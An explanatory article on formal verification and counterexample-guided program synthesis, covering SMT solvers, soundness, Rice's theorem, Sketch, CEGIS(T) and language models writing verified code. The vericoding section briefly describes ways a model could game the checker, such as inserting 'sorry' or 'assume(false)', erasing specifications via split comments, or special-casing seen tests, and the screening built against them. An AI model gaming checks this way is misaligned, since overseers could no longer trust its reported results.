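# Counterexample-guided synthesis and kernel verifiers as checks on generated programs

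## Generators, checkers and specifications

Formal verification proves mathematically what a program will do before it runs. Program synthesis is an automated search for a program that meets a stated requirement. The two fields overlap when one procedure, the generator, proposes programs and another, the checker, decides which of them may run. The generator can be a constraint solver, an enumerative search, a language model or a person. A checker that reasons about every input the program could receive is called a verifier. A proposed program is called a candidate until the checker decides whether it may run.

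People usually trust a program because they trust its author, but they don't need to trust the author if a checker proves that the program has the property that matters. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea to the kernel, the core of an operating system, where one stray write to memory can crash the machine. Their kernel accepts machine code from an unknown source if the code comes with a formal proof that it obeys a published safety policy. For their network packet filters, checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once, and the filters then ran with no further checks. The untrusted supplier of the code had to produce the proof, which was the hard part.

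### A specification for one small program

A checker needs something to check against. A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do or must never do. Take the request "return the largest number in a list". Call the list a, with entries a[0] to a[n−1] and n at least 1, and call the result m. The specification has two clauses:

- m ≥ a[i] for every i from 0 to n−1
- m = a[i] for at least one such i

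The second clause is easy to forget. Without it, a program that always returns the largest number the machine can store would pass. A verifier could not detect the omission because, as *claimcheck* (2026) points out, it works only from the specification, not from the English request behind it.

Here is a candidate:

```
m = 0
for i = 0 to n-1:
    if a[i] > m then m = a[i]
return m
```

The candidate correctly returns 9 on the list [4, 9, 2], but on [−3, −5] it returns 0, which is not in the list. The second list is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the candidate violates the specification. Initializing m to a[0] and starting the loop at i = 1 fixes the error.

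The faulty candidate can return a wrong answer, but it never reads memory outside the list and always stops after n passes, even when the list is empty. These are safety properties. (Logicians class termination as a "liveness" property, but for a kernel the two belong together, since a program that never returns can do as much damage as one that overwrites memory.) Functional correctness is the separate requirement that the program return the right answer. Neither property implies the other. The repaired program returns the right answer on every non-empty list, but on an empty list it reads a[0], which does not exist, so it is unsafe unless something guarantees that n is at least 1.

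One safety specification can cover every program a kernel loads, but checking functional correctness requires a new specification for each task, and someone has to write each one correctly.

### From tests to proofs

The easiest check is to run the candidate on some inputs and look at the results. This would have caught the faulty program only if somebody had thought to try a list of only negative numbers. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used to reveal bugs but "never to show their absence". That is slightly overstated, since the same essay allows an exception. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on the sentence, notes that a function with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them. The exception rarely helps, because there are usually too many inputs to try. There are 2⁶⁴ lists of just two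 32-bit integers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Reviews and testing can also miss bugs at large companies with good engineers. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Amazon's database DynamoDB that "passed unnoticed through extensive design reviews, code reviews, and testing".

A proof covers all inputs at once, but it needs an exact account of what the program text means. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with a factorial function written almost identically in OCaml and Haskell. For an input of 30, the Haskell version returns a 33-digit number and the OCaml version returns 458793068007522304. OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed width and wrap around when they overflow, while Haskell's can grow, so a proof about either program must account for how its integers behave.

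Such proofs usually rely on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver takes a logical formula with unknowns, such as integers, fixed-width machine words or arrays, and tries to decide whether any values make the formula true. If some do, it returns "sat" and those values. If none do, it returns "unsat". On hard formulas it may stop without an answer or run out of time.

To turn "this program is correct" into a question of that form, one negates it. Course notes from the University of Washington describe the pattern: state the property, assert its opposite, and ask the solver for an input that makes the opposite true. For lists of exactly two numbers, the faulty candidate computes

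- m₁ = a[0] if a[0] > 0, otherwise 0
- m = a[1] if a[1] > m₁, otherwise m₁

and the violation formula is

m < a[0], or m < a[1], or (m ≠ a[0] and m ≠ a[1]).

The solver can return "sat" with the earlier counterexample, a[0] = −3 and a[1] = −5. For the repaired program, m is a[1] if a[1] > a[0] and a[0] otherwise. Either way, m is one of the two numbers and at least as large as the other, so no values make the violation formula true. The solver therefore returns "unsat", a result that holds for every pair of integers, including those that are never tested.

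To cover lists of every length, the verifier uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. For the repaired program, the invariant is that m equals one of the entries read so far and is no smaller than any of them. The verifier checks whether the invariant can be false before the first pass, whether a pass can start with it true and end with it false, and whether it can be true after the last pass while the specification is false. If all three queries return "unsat", they form a proof by induction. A person or a procedure still has to find the invariant, which is much of the work of verifying larger programs.

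Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, uses the same negated question. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), Verus translates a program and its specification into SMT queries and accepts the program if the solver, z3, returns "unsat" for every query.

### Two ways of being wrong

False acceptance means accepting a program that lacks the property, and false rejection means rejecting one that has it. A checker is sound if it never falsely accepts a program, and complete if it never falsely rejects one. A checker that tried only the input [4, 9, 2] would be unsound, because it would accept the faulty maximum program. A checker that rejected every program containing a loop would be incomplete, because it would reject the repaired program along with the faulty one.

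Bertrand Meyer observes in Communications of the ACM that a checker can trivially be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. He also warns that both terms depend on what the checker is for. Suppose an analyser wrongly reports that some code can never run. If the tool only warns programmers about bad style, this is a false alarm and the tool is incomplete. If a compiler uses the report to delete the code, the same mistake makes the tool unsound. The labels "false positive" and "false negative" also swap depending on whether one is looking for good programs or bad ones, which is a good reason to speak of acceptance and rejection instead.

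Ideally, a checker would be sound and complete and would always halt with an answer. By Rice's theorem, no such checker can exist for properties of program behavior in any general-purpose programming language. The maximum program is enough to show why the theorem holds.

Suppose a perfect checker for the maximum specification existed. For any program A and input x, we could build a program T that runs A on x, discards the result, and then correctly computes the maximum of its list. T meets the specification exactly when A halts on x, because if A runs forever, T never returns anything. Checking T would therefore determine whether A halts on x. But no procedure can decide halting in general. If one existed, it could be used to write a program that takes a program's text, determines whether that program halts when given its own text, and then loops forever if it does and halts if it doesn't.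 Given its own text, this program would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

An analysis must therefore fall short in at least one of three ways, which lecture slides from the University of Maryland list: it may fail to terminate, raise false alarms, or miss errors. A checker that guards a kernel must always return a verdict and must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a bad program, so it has to reject some good ones. A hand-made list of exceptions would not fix this, because if the checker wrongly rejected only finitely many programs, listing them all would make it perfect, which is impossible.

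The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about all programs, but not one that is right about a great many. Meyer notes that termination analysers give sound answers for very large classes of programs, particularly if the programmer supplies a "variant", a quantity that shrinks with each pass through a loop and cannot shrink forever. In the maximum program, n − i is a variant. A designer can also restrict the language until the question becomes decidable, for example by allowing only loops with a fixed bound.

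In practice, a checker can reject a correct program even when the program is simple. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) gives the example of a loop in which a counter i starts at 0, sometimes goes up by one, and returns to 0 whenever it passes 42. The program asserts that i is below 1000, which is true. A textbook range analysis, which keeps an interval of possible values for each variable, computes [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2]. To avoid continuing forever, it then jumps to "0 or anything above", which is too wide to prove the assertion. The interval [0, 42] would prove it, and the analysis succeeds if it starts from that interval, even though this is less precise information than i starting at 0. Because the program is correct, a programmer could spend a long time looking for a fault after such a rejection.

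How much false rejections matter depends on who has to deal with them. Meyer holds that missed errors do more damage than false alarms, but adds that in practice false alarms make an analyser fall out of use, because people stop reading its reports. A generator that produces candidates easily can try again, so it can probably tolerate more false rejections than a human programmer would. It still fails if the checker rejects every good program it can produce.

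### What remains trusted

The trusted computing base of a correctness proof is everything that must be right for the proof's guarantee to hold. For the maximum program, it includes the specification, the translation of the code into a formula, the solver, the compiler and the hardware that runs the code. It does not include the generator, because even an unreliable or hostile generator cannot make a sound checker accept a bad program, though it can make the checker run longer.

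The solver is harder to trust than it looks. Anyone can confirm a "sat" answer by running the program on −3 and −5, but Philipp stresses that an "unsat" answer, the one needed to accept a program, leaves nothing to inspect. Philipp therefore treats solvers as untrusted, along with the AI agents that write the code and the proofs, and accepts a solver's answer only if a separately verified checker has approved a machine-checkable proof of it, called a certificate. Philipp still has to trust the core of a proof assistant, compilers, the front end of Verus, the parsers that read input files, and the human review of the specifications.

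Items on such a list can be mundane. Testers sometimes plant defects in a program to see whether anything catches them. One such trial swapped the exit calls in a version of Philipp's checker. The proofs about the checker still went through, but it printed "verified" on every rejection. The checking logic was sound, but the proofs didn't cover the few lines that reported its verdict. In a later version, the proofs also covered the choice of verdict, so only the printing itself had to be trusted.

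### A loop and a gate

A checker can run inside a loop, where each rejection helps shape the next candidate. When the faulty maximum program fails on [−3, −5], that list goes back to the generator, and every later candidate must handle it correctly before it gets a full check. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, is the classic form of this loop. Synthesis is a harder problem than verification because it involves determining whether there is a program that no input breaks, rather than whether any input breaks one fixed program. The specification usually concerns functional correctness, since the aim is a program that does a particular job. A rejection that comes with a real counterexample is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the candidate on that input and watch it fail.

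The other way is to check a program once, when somebody asks a system to load it. Linux does this for eBPF, the bytecode in which users supply small programs to run inside the kernel. A verifier must accept each program as safe before it can run, but the kernel has no specification of what the program should do. A maximum routine that returned 0 for [−3, −5] could pass, since it terminates and accesses only memory it is allowed to. If the verifier rejects a program, either because it is dangerous or because the verifier could not prove it safe, its author has to rewrite it and submit it again.

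## How counterexamples steer the search for a program

Write φ(x, y) for the statement that y is an acceptable output on input x. The synthesis problem is to find out whether

there is a program P such that, for all inputs x, φ(x, P(x)),

and to produce P if there is one. When P is fixed, an SMT solver can check it, because the opposite of "P is right on all inputs" is "P is wrong on some input", and solvers are good at looking for one input. Negation doesn't help with synthesis. The opposite of the synthesis statement is "every program is wrong on some input", which still has an "every" in it.

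Leaving out the "for all" makes the problem easy to solve, but the answer is useless because it only has to work for one input. The University of Washington notes give the example of finding a constant c such that c·x = x + x for every integer x. If the solver treats both c and x as unknowns, it returns c = 0 and x = 0. Those values satisfy the equation, but only c = 2 works for every x.

If the set of inputs is finite, one could write out the condition once for each input and ask for a program that satisfies every copy. For a single 32-bit input, that means more than four billion copies. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2013) mentions problems with up to 2¹²⁸ inputs and more than 2³⁰⁰ candidate programs, too many of either to list.

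### The loop

CEGIS replaces "all inputs" with a short list, and lengthens the list only when a candidate turns out to be wrong:

```
stored = [one input, often a random one]
repeat:
    P = a candidate with φ(x, P(x)) true for every x in stored
    if there is no such P:  stop, "no program in this space meets φ"
    x = an input with φ(x, P(x)) false
    if there is no such x:  return P
    add x to stored
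```

Each search now has only one kind of unknown, because the generator looks for P with the inputs fixed as numbers, and the verifier looks for x with the program fixed. A solver can do both jobs, and neither query contains a "for all" over an astronomically large set. The word "inductive" in the loop's full name refers to the way the generator generalizes from a few examples. Those generalizations can easily be wrong, and the verifier catches the mistakes.

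The loop can end in two ways. If the verifier shows that no input breaks P, then P meets the specification and the loop returns it. If the generator searches the whole space and finds no candidate that is right on the stored inputs, this proves that the space contains no correct program, since a correct program would be right on those inputs too. This proof requires a generator such as a solver, because a language model can't search the whole space. A larger space may still contain a correct program, so the usual response is to widen the space and run the loop again.

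### Finding one constant

A programmer wants to change the lowest 1 in a four-bit number x (0 to 15) to a 0 and leave the other bits alone, so that 12 (1100) becomes 8 (1000) and 0 stays 0. The programmer remembers that x AND (x + h) does this for some constant h, but has forgotten the value of h. Here AND keeps a 1 only where both numbers have one, and addition wraps around at 16.

The generator always proposes the smallest h consistent with the stored inputs, and the verifier always returns the smallest x that fails, so the run is reproducible. The list starts with x = 0.

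On x = 0 the formula gives 0 for every h, so all 16 constants are consistent and the generator proposes h = 0. That program returns x unchanged. It fails first on x = 1, where it returns 1 instead of 0. Storing x = 1 adds the condition 1 AND (1 + h) = 0, which holds only if 1 + h is even, so every even h drops out. The generator proposes h = 1, and the run continues like this:

| Stored inputs | Values of h still consistent | Proposed h | Smallest failing x | Output there | Correct output |
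|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | the 8 odd values | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 7, 15 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 15 | 15 | none | | |

Adding 15 to a four-bit number is the same as subtracting 1, so the answer is x AND (x − 1). This is correct for all 16 inputs. Subtracting 1 from a non-zero x turns its lowest 1 into a 0 and the 0s below it into 1s, and leaves the bits above it unchanged. The AND then keeps those upper bits and clears the rest. For x = 0, the result is 0.

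Each counterexample in this run settles one bit of h, which halves the number of constants left. On 32-bit numbers, the same rules would need 32 counterexamples, out of more than four billion possible inputs. The loop would have needed one counterexample instead of four if the verifier had returned the largest failing input, 15, instead of the smallest. All four bits of 15 are 1, so 15 AND (15 + h) equals 15 + h. The result must be 14, which forces h = 15.

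### Why the loop ends, and when it doesn't

Suppose there are N candidate programs, and let C be the set of candidates that are right on every stored input. The proposed program P is in C. If the verifier returns a counterexample x, P is wrong on x, so storing x removes P from C. Storing x may also remove other candidates, but it can never add one back. Each counterexample therefore removes at least one member of C, so there can be at most N counterexamples.

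The inputs give a second limit. P was right on all the stored inputs, so x can't be one of them, and the loop never stores the same counterexample twice. The number of counterexamples is therefore at most the smaller of N and M. Solar-Lezama gives the larger of the two as the bound, which is true but weaker than necessary. The argument assumes that both searches always finish with an answer, but a solver that runs out of time proves nothing.

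The loop can reach this bound. One of Solar-Lezama's benchmarks implements the addition of two 4-bit numbers as a lookup table in which every entry is blank. Each input gives information about only one entry, so the loop needs as many rounds as there are inputs.

If the candidate space and the input space are both infinite, the loop may run forever. In Solar-Lezama's example, the task is to find one integer whose bit number i equals i mod 2 for every i. No integer has this property, since it would need infinitely many ones. But for any finite list of positions, some integer has the right bits. The generator can therefore always propose another integer, the verifier can always find a counterexample at a higher position, and the loop never reports that the problem has no solution.

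### Sketches and grammars

In sketching, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed from 2005 on, a programmer defines the space of candidates by writing a partial program with "??" in place of each missing piece. In the core language, each of these holes stands for an unknown integer. The formula x AND (x + ??) from the example above is a sketch.

The specification can also be an ordinary program, usually a slow and obvious one that the finished sketch must match. If that program has a bug, the synthesized one will have it too. Solar-Lezama gives the example of isolating the lowest 0 in a 32-bit word. The obvious program checks the bits one by one. The sketch is ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), where ~ flips every bit and & is AND. The system fills the holes with 0 and 1 in under a second. The same sketch can also isolate the lowest 1, with −1 and 0 in the holes.

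Integer holes can also stand for choices between statements. To swap x and y without a third variable, a programmer may recall that the trick is to assign x XOR y repeatedly (XOR gives a 1 where two bits differ), but not which variable receives it each time. The sketch has three steps, each with a hole that selects the target. That makes eight programs, of which two are correct. The system found the one that assigns to y, then x, then y. (The other assigns to x, then y, then x.)

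The search space can be large even for a short program. In *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík took an exam question that fewer than 30% of the students had answered correctly, which asked for a queue that several threads can use at once without locks. A co-author who hadn't seen the solution listed the statements that the "enqueue" operation might need and left their order and details open. This gave 1,975,680 candidates for about ten lines of code, and their synthesizer found a correct one. In a programming contest, an entrant used an earlier version of the synthesizer to rewrite a 4 × 4 matrix transpose with special processor instructions. It took 33 minutes, compared with the half day he had spent doing it by hand.

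In a concurrent program, the result depends on how the threads' steps interleave, so a failing input alone isn't enough to reproduce a failure. The verifier instead returns a trace, a record of the order in which the steps ran before the failure. Other candidates may not contain the same steps as the one that produced the trace, so the system extracts the ordering of events behind the failure, as Solar-Lezama explains in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*. Later candidates must either work under that ordering or use locks to prevent it.

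A grammar leaves more to the generator than a sketch with a few holes. For the bit tricks above, the grammar could be

E → x | constant | ~E | E + E | E & E | E ^ E

where ^ is XOR and a limit on nesting keeps the space finite. The user no longer has to remember the shape of the trick. Syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS, which Rajeev Alur and colleagues introduced in 2013, turned this into a general way of stating synthesis problems. The user supplies a logical formula for what the program must do and a grammar for what it may look like, and any algorithm can then attack the problem. CEGIS is one such algorithm.

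A programmer can easily leave a necessary ingredient out of a sketch or grammar, and the loop then correctly reports that no candidate works. Solar-Lezama gives the example of forgetting that a pointer might have to be null. The failure message does little to help the programmer find the omission, because a partial program can be harder to debug than a complete one.

When a sketch has a solution, the loop usually needs very few rounds. Solar-Lezama explains this with the "bounded observation hypothesis", which holds that a few inputs covering the common case and the corner cases are usually enough to exclude every wrong candidate. For removing an element from a linked list, the corner cases are the first element, the last element, and a list of length one. The hypothesis is empirical, and the lookup table shows that it can fail.

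The Sketch system solved 30 problems repeatedly with different random choices. A straight line fitted to the results gives about 2.2 rounds plus 0.0655 of a round for every doubling of the number of distinct candidates, or roughly 9 rounds for 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and 22 for 2³⁰⁰. The fit explains about two thirds of the variation between problems. In a separate sketch of the AES cipher, the system found more than 1,024 unknown 32-bit constants after trying only 600 candidates.

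A search that takes few rounds can still be slow, because every stored input adds constraints to the generator's query. The hardest sketches for their size were bit manipulations, all at most 47 lines long. A single 32-bit hole has billions of possible values, and each bit of the output may depend on every hole in the program.

### Learning more than one input at a time

Finding a constant can take many attempts when each counterexample rules out only one value. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories*, by Abate, David and colleagues, gives the example of a function that must be negative for x below 334455 and zero otherwise. If the generator already has the form "if x < ?, return −1, otherwise 0", it may try 0 for the missing constant and get the counterexample x = 0, then try 1 and get x = 1, and so on for more than 334,000 counterexamples.

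The same problem arises in verification, where synthesis can supply the loop invariants that a proof needs. One test program counts x up from 0 while x ≤ 100000, then asserts that x < 100005. A suitable invariant is x < 100002. People see this quickly, but CVC4 and EUSolver, two leading synthesizers of the time, failed to find an invariant within an hour.

CEGIS(T) adds a second solver for a theory T, such as linear arithmetic. When the verifier rejects a candidate that contains constants, the system replaces them with unknowns, leaving a skeleton of the program. The theory solver then determines whether any values for the unknowns would make the skeleton correct on every input. If so, those values complete the program. If not, the generator receives a constraint that excludes the whole skeleton, in addition to the usual counterexample.

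For the function above, suppose the generator first proposes "return 0". The skeleton is "return v", and v would have to be both negative and zero. No value works, which rules out every program that returns a constant. The next proposal might be "if x < 100, return −3, otherwise 1", with the skeleton "if x < v₁, return v₂, otherwise v₃". Here v₂ must be negative for small inputs, v₃ must be zero for large inputs, and v₁ must be exactly 334455. The theory solver finds such values, and the search ends after two proposals.

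The theory solver must itself handle a "for all x" condition, which CEGIS was designed to avoid. It can because the skeleton is fixed and only a few numbers are unknown. Abate and colleagues built one version around Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable from a set of linear inequalities by combining its upper and lower bounds. Another version uses an SMT solver that accepts quantified formulas.

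With a limit of ten minutes per problem, plain CEGIS solved 35 of 80 test problems, the SMT version of CEGIS(T) solved 56 and the Fourier–Motzkin version 33, so CEGIS(T) improved on plain CEGIS only with the stronger solver. The grammars were removed from the problems beforehand because they already contained the constants. Most of the improvement came from invariants, where the SMT version solved 33 of 48 problems and plain CEGIS 16. CVC4 solved only 30 of the 80 problems, but it solved all 7 that called for long programs made of comparisons, such as finding the largest of ten numbers, while the SMT version solved 3. The tests used CVC4 1.5, an old release, so they are weak evidence of how current solvers compare.

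### What a loop can learn in an infinite space

The termination proof does not apply when there are infinitely many candidates, but one can still determine which programs a loop can eventually find. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) studies this question for a wider family of methods, which it calls oracle-guided inductive synthesis. In these methods, the checker is an "oracle" that may answer several kinds of query. In CEGIS, the generator needs two kinds, one requesting an example of correct behavior and one requesting a counterexample to a candidate.

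The synthesizer can also query the oracle for a distinguishing input. Given a candidate, the oracle looks for a different program that agrees with it on all the examples so far, and an input on which the two disagree. The correct output for that input rules out at least one of them. When only one program is left, a single full check decides whether it is correct. This saves effort when checking a candidate against the complete specification is difficult, as in the analysis of deliberately obscured malware.

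In their theory of CEGIS, Jha and Seshia represent a program as a set of natural numbers, each encoding one possible behavior. The correct program is the target set. The generator receives a stream of examples that eventually includes every member of the target, and a counterexample is a number that belongs to the candidate but not to the target. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it always proposes the target, even if it can't detect when it has reached that point. Jha and Seshia study which families of targets have a single generator that can learn every target in the family, whatever valid examples and counterexamples it receives.

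Jha and Seshia show that receiving the smallest counterexamples, rather than arbitrary ones, doesn't extend what a generator can learn, even though a small failing case is easier to diagnose. From any counterexample c, the generator can find the smallest one itself. It proposes each member of its candidate up to c as a one-element set, in increasing order, until the oracle rejects one. The proof assumes an oracle that will check these artificial proposals, and it ignores the time they take.

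Limiting the size of counterexamples affects the search for a program. Jha and Seshia call counterexamples constant-bounded if the oracle returns only those below a fixed bound B, as a verifier might if it explores executions only up to a fixed length. They call counterexamples positive-history-bounded if the oracle returns only those smaller than the largest correct example seen so far. This happens, for example, when engineers simulate a system only for as long as its longest known good run.

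A simple family of targets shows what is lost when counterexamples are restricted. It contains the set of all natural numbers and, for each natural number i, the set {0, 1, …, i}. With unrestricted counterexamples, this family is easy to learn. The generator first proposes the set of all natural numbers. If there is no counterexample, that set is the target. Otherwise the target is finite, and the generator proposes {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on until a proposal fails. The target is the proposal before the one that failed.

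With a fixed bound B, the oracle has nothing to return whenever the target contains all the numbers below B. The generator then has to rely on the stream of examples. After any finite number of examples, the target could still be a finite set that ends there or the set of all numbers, and an argument that goes back to E. Mark Gold's work in 1967 shows that no generator can get all of these targets right. The history-bounded oracle is no better here, because every number below a member of the target is itself a member. (Jha and Seshia use the sets {n : n > i} for the fixed bound and the sets {0, …, i} on their own for the history bound. Neither family really separates the oracles, since the smallest or largest example in the stream eventually gives away i. Adding the set of all numbers to the finite ones repairs both proofs.)

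The usefulness of history-bounded counterexamples also depends on the generator's memory. A generator with unlimited memory can store every example, so history-bounded counterexamples are no more useful to it than arbitrary ones. But for a generator that can store only its current candidate and a finite amount of other information, Jha and Seshia present a family that it can learn from history-bounded counterexamples but not from arbitrary ones.

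The construction uses the oracle as a substitute for memory. The generator proposes a single number known to be outside the target. If the oracle returns that number as a counterexample, some earlier example must have been larger. If it returns nothing, no earlier example was larger. Once the generator has found a limit on the earlier examples this way, it can test the smaller numbers one at a time to reconstruct the examples it didn't store.

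The trick works, but the claim that arbitrary counterexamples can't achieve the same result is doubtful. The proof compares two finite targets that differ in one number and assumes that the oracle gives the same answers for both. If the generator may propose that number alone, as it does in the history-bounded construction, the answers will differ. The generator would eventually find every member of a finite target by testing one number at a time. The reversal therefore seems to depend on forbidding questions that the other half of the argument allows.

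For finite spaces, Jha and Seshia connect the number of examples to the teaching dimension, a measure from learning theory. It is the number of examples that a teacher who knows the target needs to exclude every other program in the space, when the target is the hardest one to teach. For the formula x AND (x + h) it is 1, because each of the 16 constants gives a different output on x = 15. For the blank lookup table it is the number of entries, which explains why that benchmark took so long. It can be as high as N − 1 for a space of N programs.

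Jha and Seshia prove that synthesis with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They also give the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the rounds of the loop when only one program is correct. The bound holds if the loop has to exclude every other program, but a verifier will accept a correct candidate before the others have been excluded. For example, if the candidates are the functions on n possible inputs that return 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one input, a teacher needs n examples to distinguish the all-zero function from the rest. A loop that proposes the all-zero function first finishes immediately if it is correct, and after one counterexample if it isn't.

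### When the verifier checks only part of the input space

A program the loop produces is only as trustworthy as the last check it passed. In the earlier four-bit example, if the verifier tries only the inputs from 0 to 7, the loop stops at h = 7, which is right on all eight of those inputs but wrong on every input from 8 to 15.

Sketch uses a verifier of this kind, a bounded model checker. It translates the program into a formula that covers inputs up to a chosen size and a chosen number of passes through each loop, then searches the formula for a failure. For most of the integer benchmarks, Solar-Lezama checked inputs from 0 to 8. For Karatsuba multiplication, a fast method for large numbers, the check covered four-digit numbers with two bits per digit. The checks on concurrent programs had similar limits. Solar-Lezama reports that the system checked its solution for a barrier, which makes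 threads wait for each other, for three threads and three rounds.

The integer programs that passed turned out to be correct in general, but Solar-Lezama could establish this only by examining them by hand. This is encouraging for these benchmarks, because short programs with few constants have little room to be right up to 8 and wrong at 9, but it doesn't guarantee that other programs that pass will be correct. The check is stronger for the bit manipulations because their inputs have a fixed width. The formula can cover all of those inputs, so if the check finds no counterexample, none exists.

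The bound on loops can cause the opposite error. If a candidate needs more passes than the limit allows, Sketch treats the run as a failure, so it can reject a correct program. It may also report that a sketch has no solution when a higher limit would have revealed one. A bound on inputs can't cause this mistake, because every counterexample found within it is an input on which the candidate really fails. If every candidate fails on at least one such input, the sketch has no correct solution.

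CEGIS works with any checker that can produce a failing input, including automated test generators, which scale to large programs but miss errors. A fast checker can handle most checks inside the loop, and a verifier that covers all inputs can then check a candidate that passes. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the synthesizer adds it to the stored list and continues the search. If verification succeeds, the guarantee covers all inputs, even if the earlier checks were bounded.

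## Language models in place of the solver

A language model can serve as the generator in the loop. The system puts the specification and the failures so far into a prompt, and the model writes the next candidate. Acceptance still depends only on the checker, so it means the same thing as it did with a solver. A model can write in a full programming language, so nobody has to define a sketch or a grammar first.

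Three of the loop's properties depended on the solver. The first was that every candidate was correct on the stored inputs, because the solver's query included those inputs as constraints. A language model reads the same inputs as text and may propose a candidate that fails on them. In the four-bit example, a model can propose h = 3 again even after x = 4 has ruled it out.

This also breaks the termination argument, which relied on each counterexample permanently removing at least one candidate. A model that keeps returning rejected candidates can make the loop run forever, even with only 16 candidates.

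With a language model in place of the solver, the loop can also no longer show that no program exists, which only an exhaustive search can do. When a model fails, the task may be impossible, or the model may be bad at it. A model with an independent one in ten chance of solving a task on each attempt will still fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

### Testing before verifying

A partial remedy is to run each new candidate on the stored counterexamples before calling the verifier. In the four-bit example, this rejects h = 3 as soon as the program returns 4 instead of 0 on x = 4. Running a program on a few inputs usually takes much less time than proving something about it.

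The test also restores part of the termination argument. Every candidate that reaches the verifier is now correct on all the stored inputs, so any counterexample the verifier returns must be new, and the earlier limit on the number of counterexamples (the number of candidates or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller) holds again. But the number of candidates the model proposes between two calls to the verifier is still unlimited, since all of them could fail the stored tests.

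A model can also pass the stored tests by treating each one as a special case. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) withheld unit tests from the models because a model can easily write a program that passes the tests it has seen. Special cases can't cause a false acceptance in the loop, since the verifier still checks every other input, but each one can waste a round, as in Solar-Lezama's blank lookup table.

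A system can keep a solver as a fallback for the language model. If the model hasn't found a correct program after a set number of tries, the solver searches a finite grammar, using the counterexamples collected from the model's candidates. The solver can reuse them because every correct program must handle those inputs, whichever generator's mistake exposed them. If the grammar contains no correct program, the solver can prove it, but the proof doesn't cover programs outside the grammar, which the model was also free to try.

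### The vericoding procedure

Bursuc and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, with no solver proposing candidates and no stored counterexamples. In their task, which they call vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. In two of the three languages they used, Dafny and Verus, the model adds annotations such as loop invariants, and an SMT solver does the rest of the proof. In the third, a proof assistant called Lean, the model writes out the proof as a series of steps, and a small core program checks it.

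One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of bits, with the lowest bit first. The specification defines the value of such a list and requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and to have a value equal to the sum of the two input values. For the inputs [1, 1] and [1], which stand for 3 and 1, the outputs [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1, 0] are both acceptable, because the specification doesn't forbid extra zeros at the end.

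The procedure for each task is a short loop:

1. A script builds a prompt from the specification and the definitions it uses, with holes where the code and the proof should go.
2. The model returns a block of text for each hole.
3. The script screens the blocks for constructs that skip the proof.
4. It inserts the blocks into the original file and runs the verifier.
5. If the blocks pass both checks, the task counts as solved. Otherwise the script puts the rejected file and the error messages into a new prompt, and the loop returns to step 2.

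Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on BigNum, a difficult set of problems about arithmetic on large numbers.

The screen is necessary because proof languages include ways to postpone a proof. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, "assume(false)" makes the verifier assume a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. A model could also try to replace the required condition on the output with "true", but the script prevents this by letting the model fill only the holes. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated that a model might open a comment in one block and close it in a later one, which would erase the specification in between, but none did. The screen is part of the trusted computing base, since any trick it misses leads to a false acceptance.

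The full benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. After dropping those that failed to compile or failed other quality checks, Bursuc and colleagues had 10,868 left for experiments. They report 4,006 of the Lean tasks separately because weak specifications made trivial solutions possible. The results for the rest were as follows:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
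|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| BigNum tasks solved by at least one model | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The best model was Claude Opus 4.1 in Dafny and GPT-5 in the other two languages. The figures usually quoted, 82%, 44% and 27%, combine the results of all nine models. A real system could also combine models, because a sound checker lets it keep any solution that passes, whichever model wrote it, though it would need up to 45 attempts on an ordinary task.

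The models wrote implementations easily and had most of their difficulty with the proofs. Longer solutions failed more often, but the length of the specification was a weak predictor of failure. Adding an English description of the task didn't help significantly in a trial on one group of problems. On an older Dafny test, where models are given the program and only have to add the missing annotations, the best single-model result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

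The gap between languages is hard to interpret, partly because Bursuc and colleagues used models to translate many of the tasks from one language to another, and the translation sometimes changed the problem. Verus programs use fixed-width integers, so a proof must also rule out overflow. For Lean, the researchers suspect that the models had trained mostly on mathematical theorems and had seen few proofs about code. They also checked a random sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations, so their proofs were valid but were about a different task from the one intended.

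### Feedback after a rejection

In CEGIS, the verifier returns an input on which the rejected program fails. A vericoding verifier often has no such input to return, because the candidate includes a proof and the error may be in the proof. For example, a correct program fails the check if its loop invariant is too weak.

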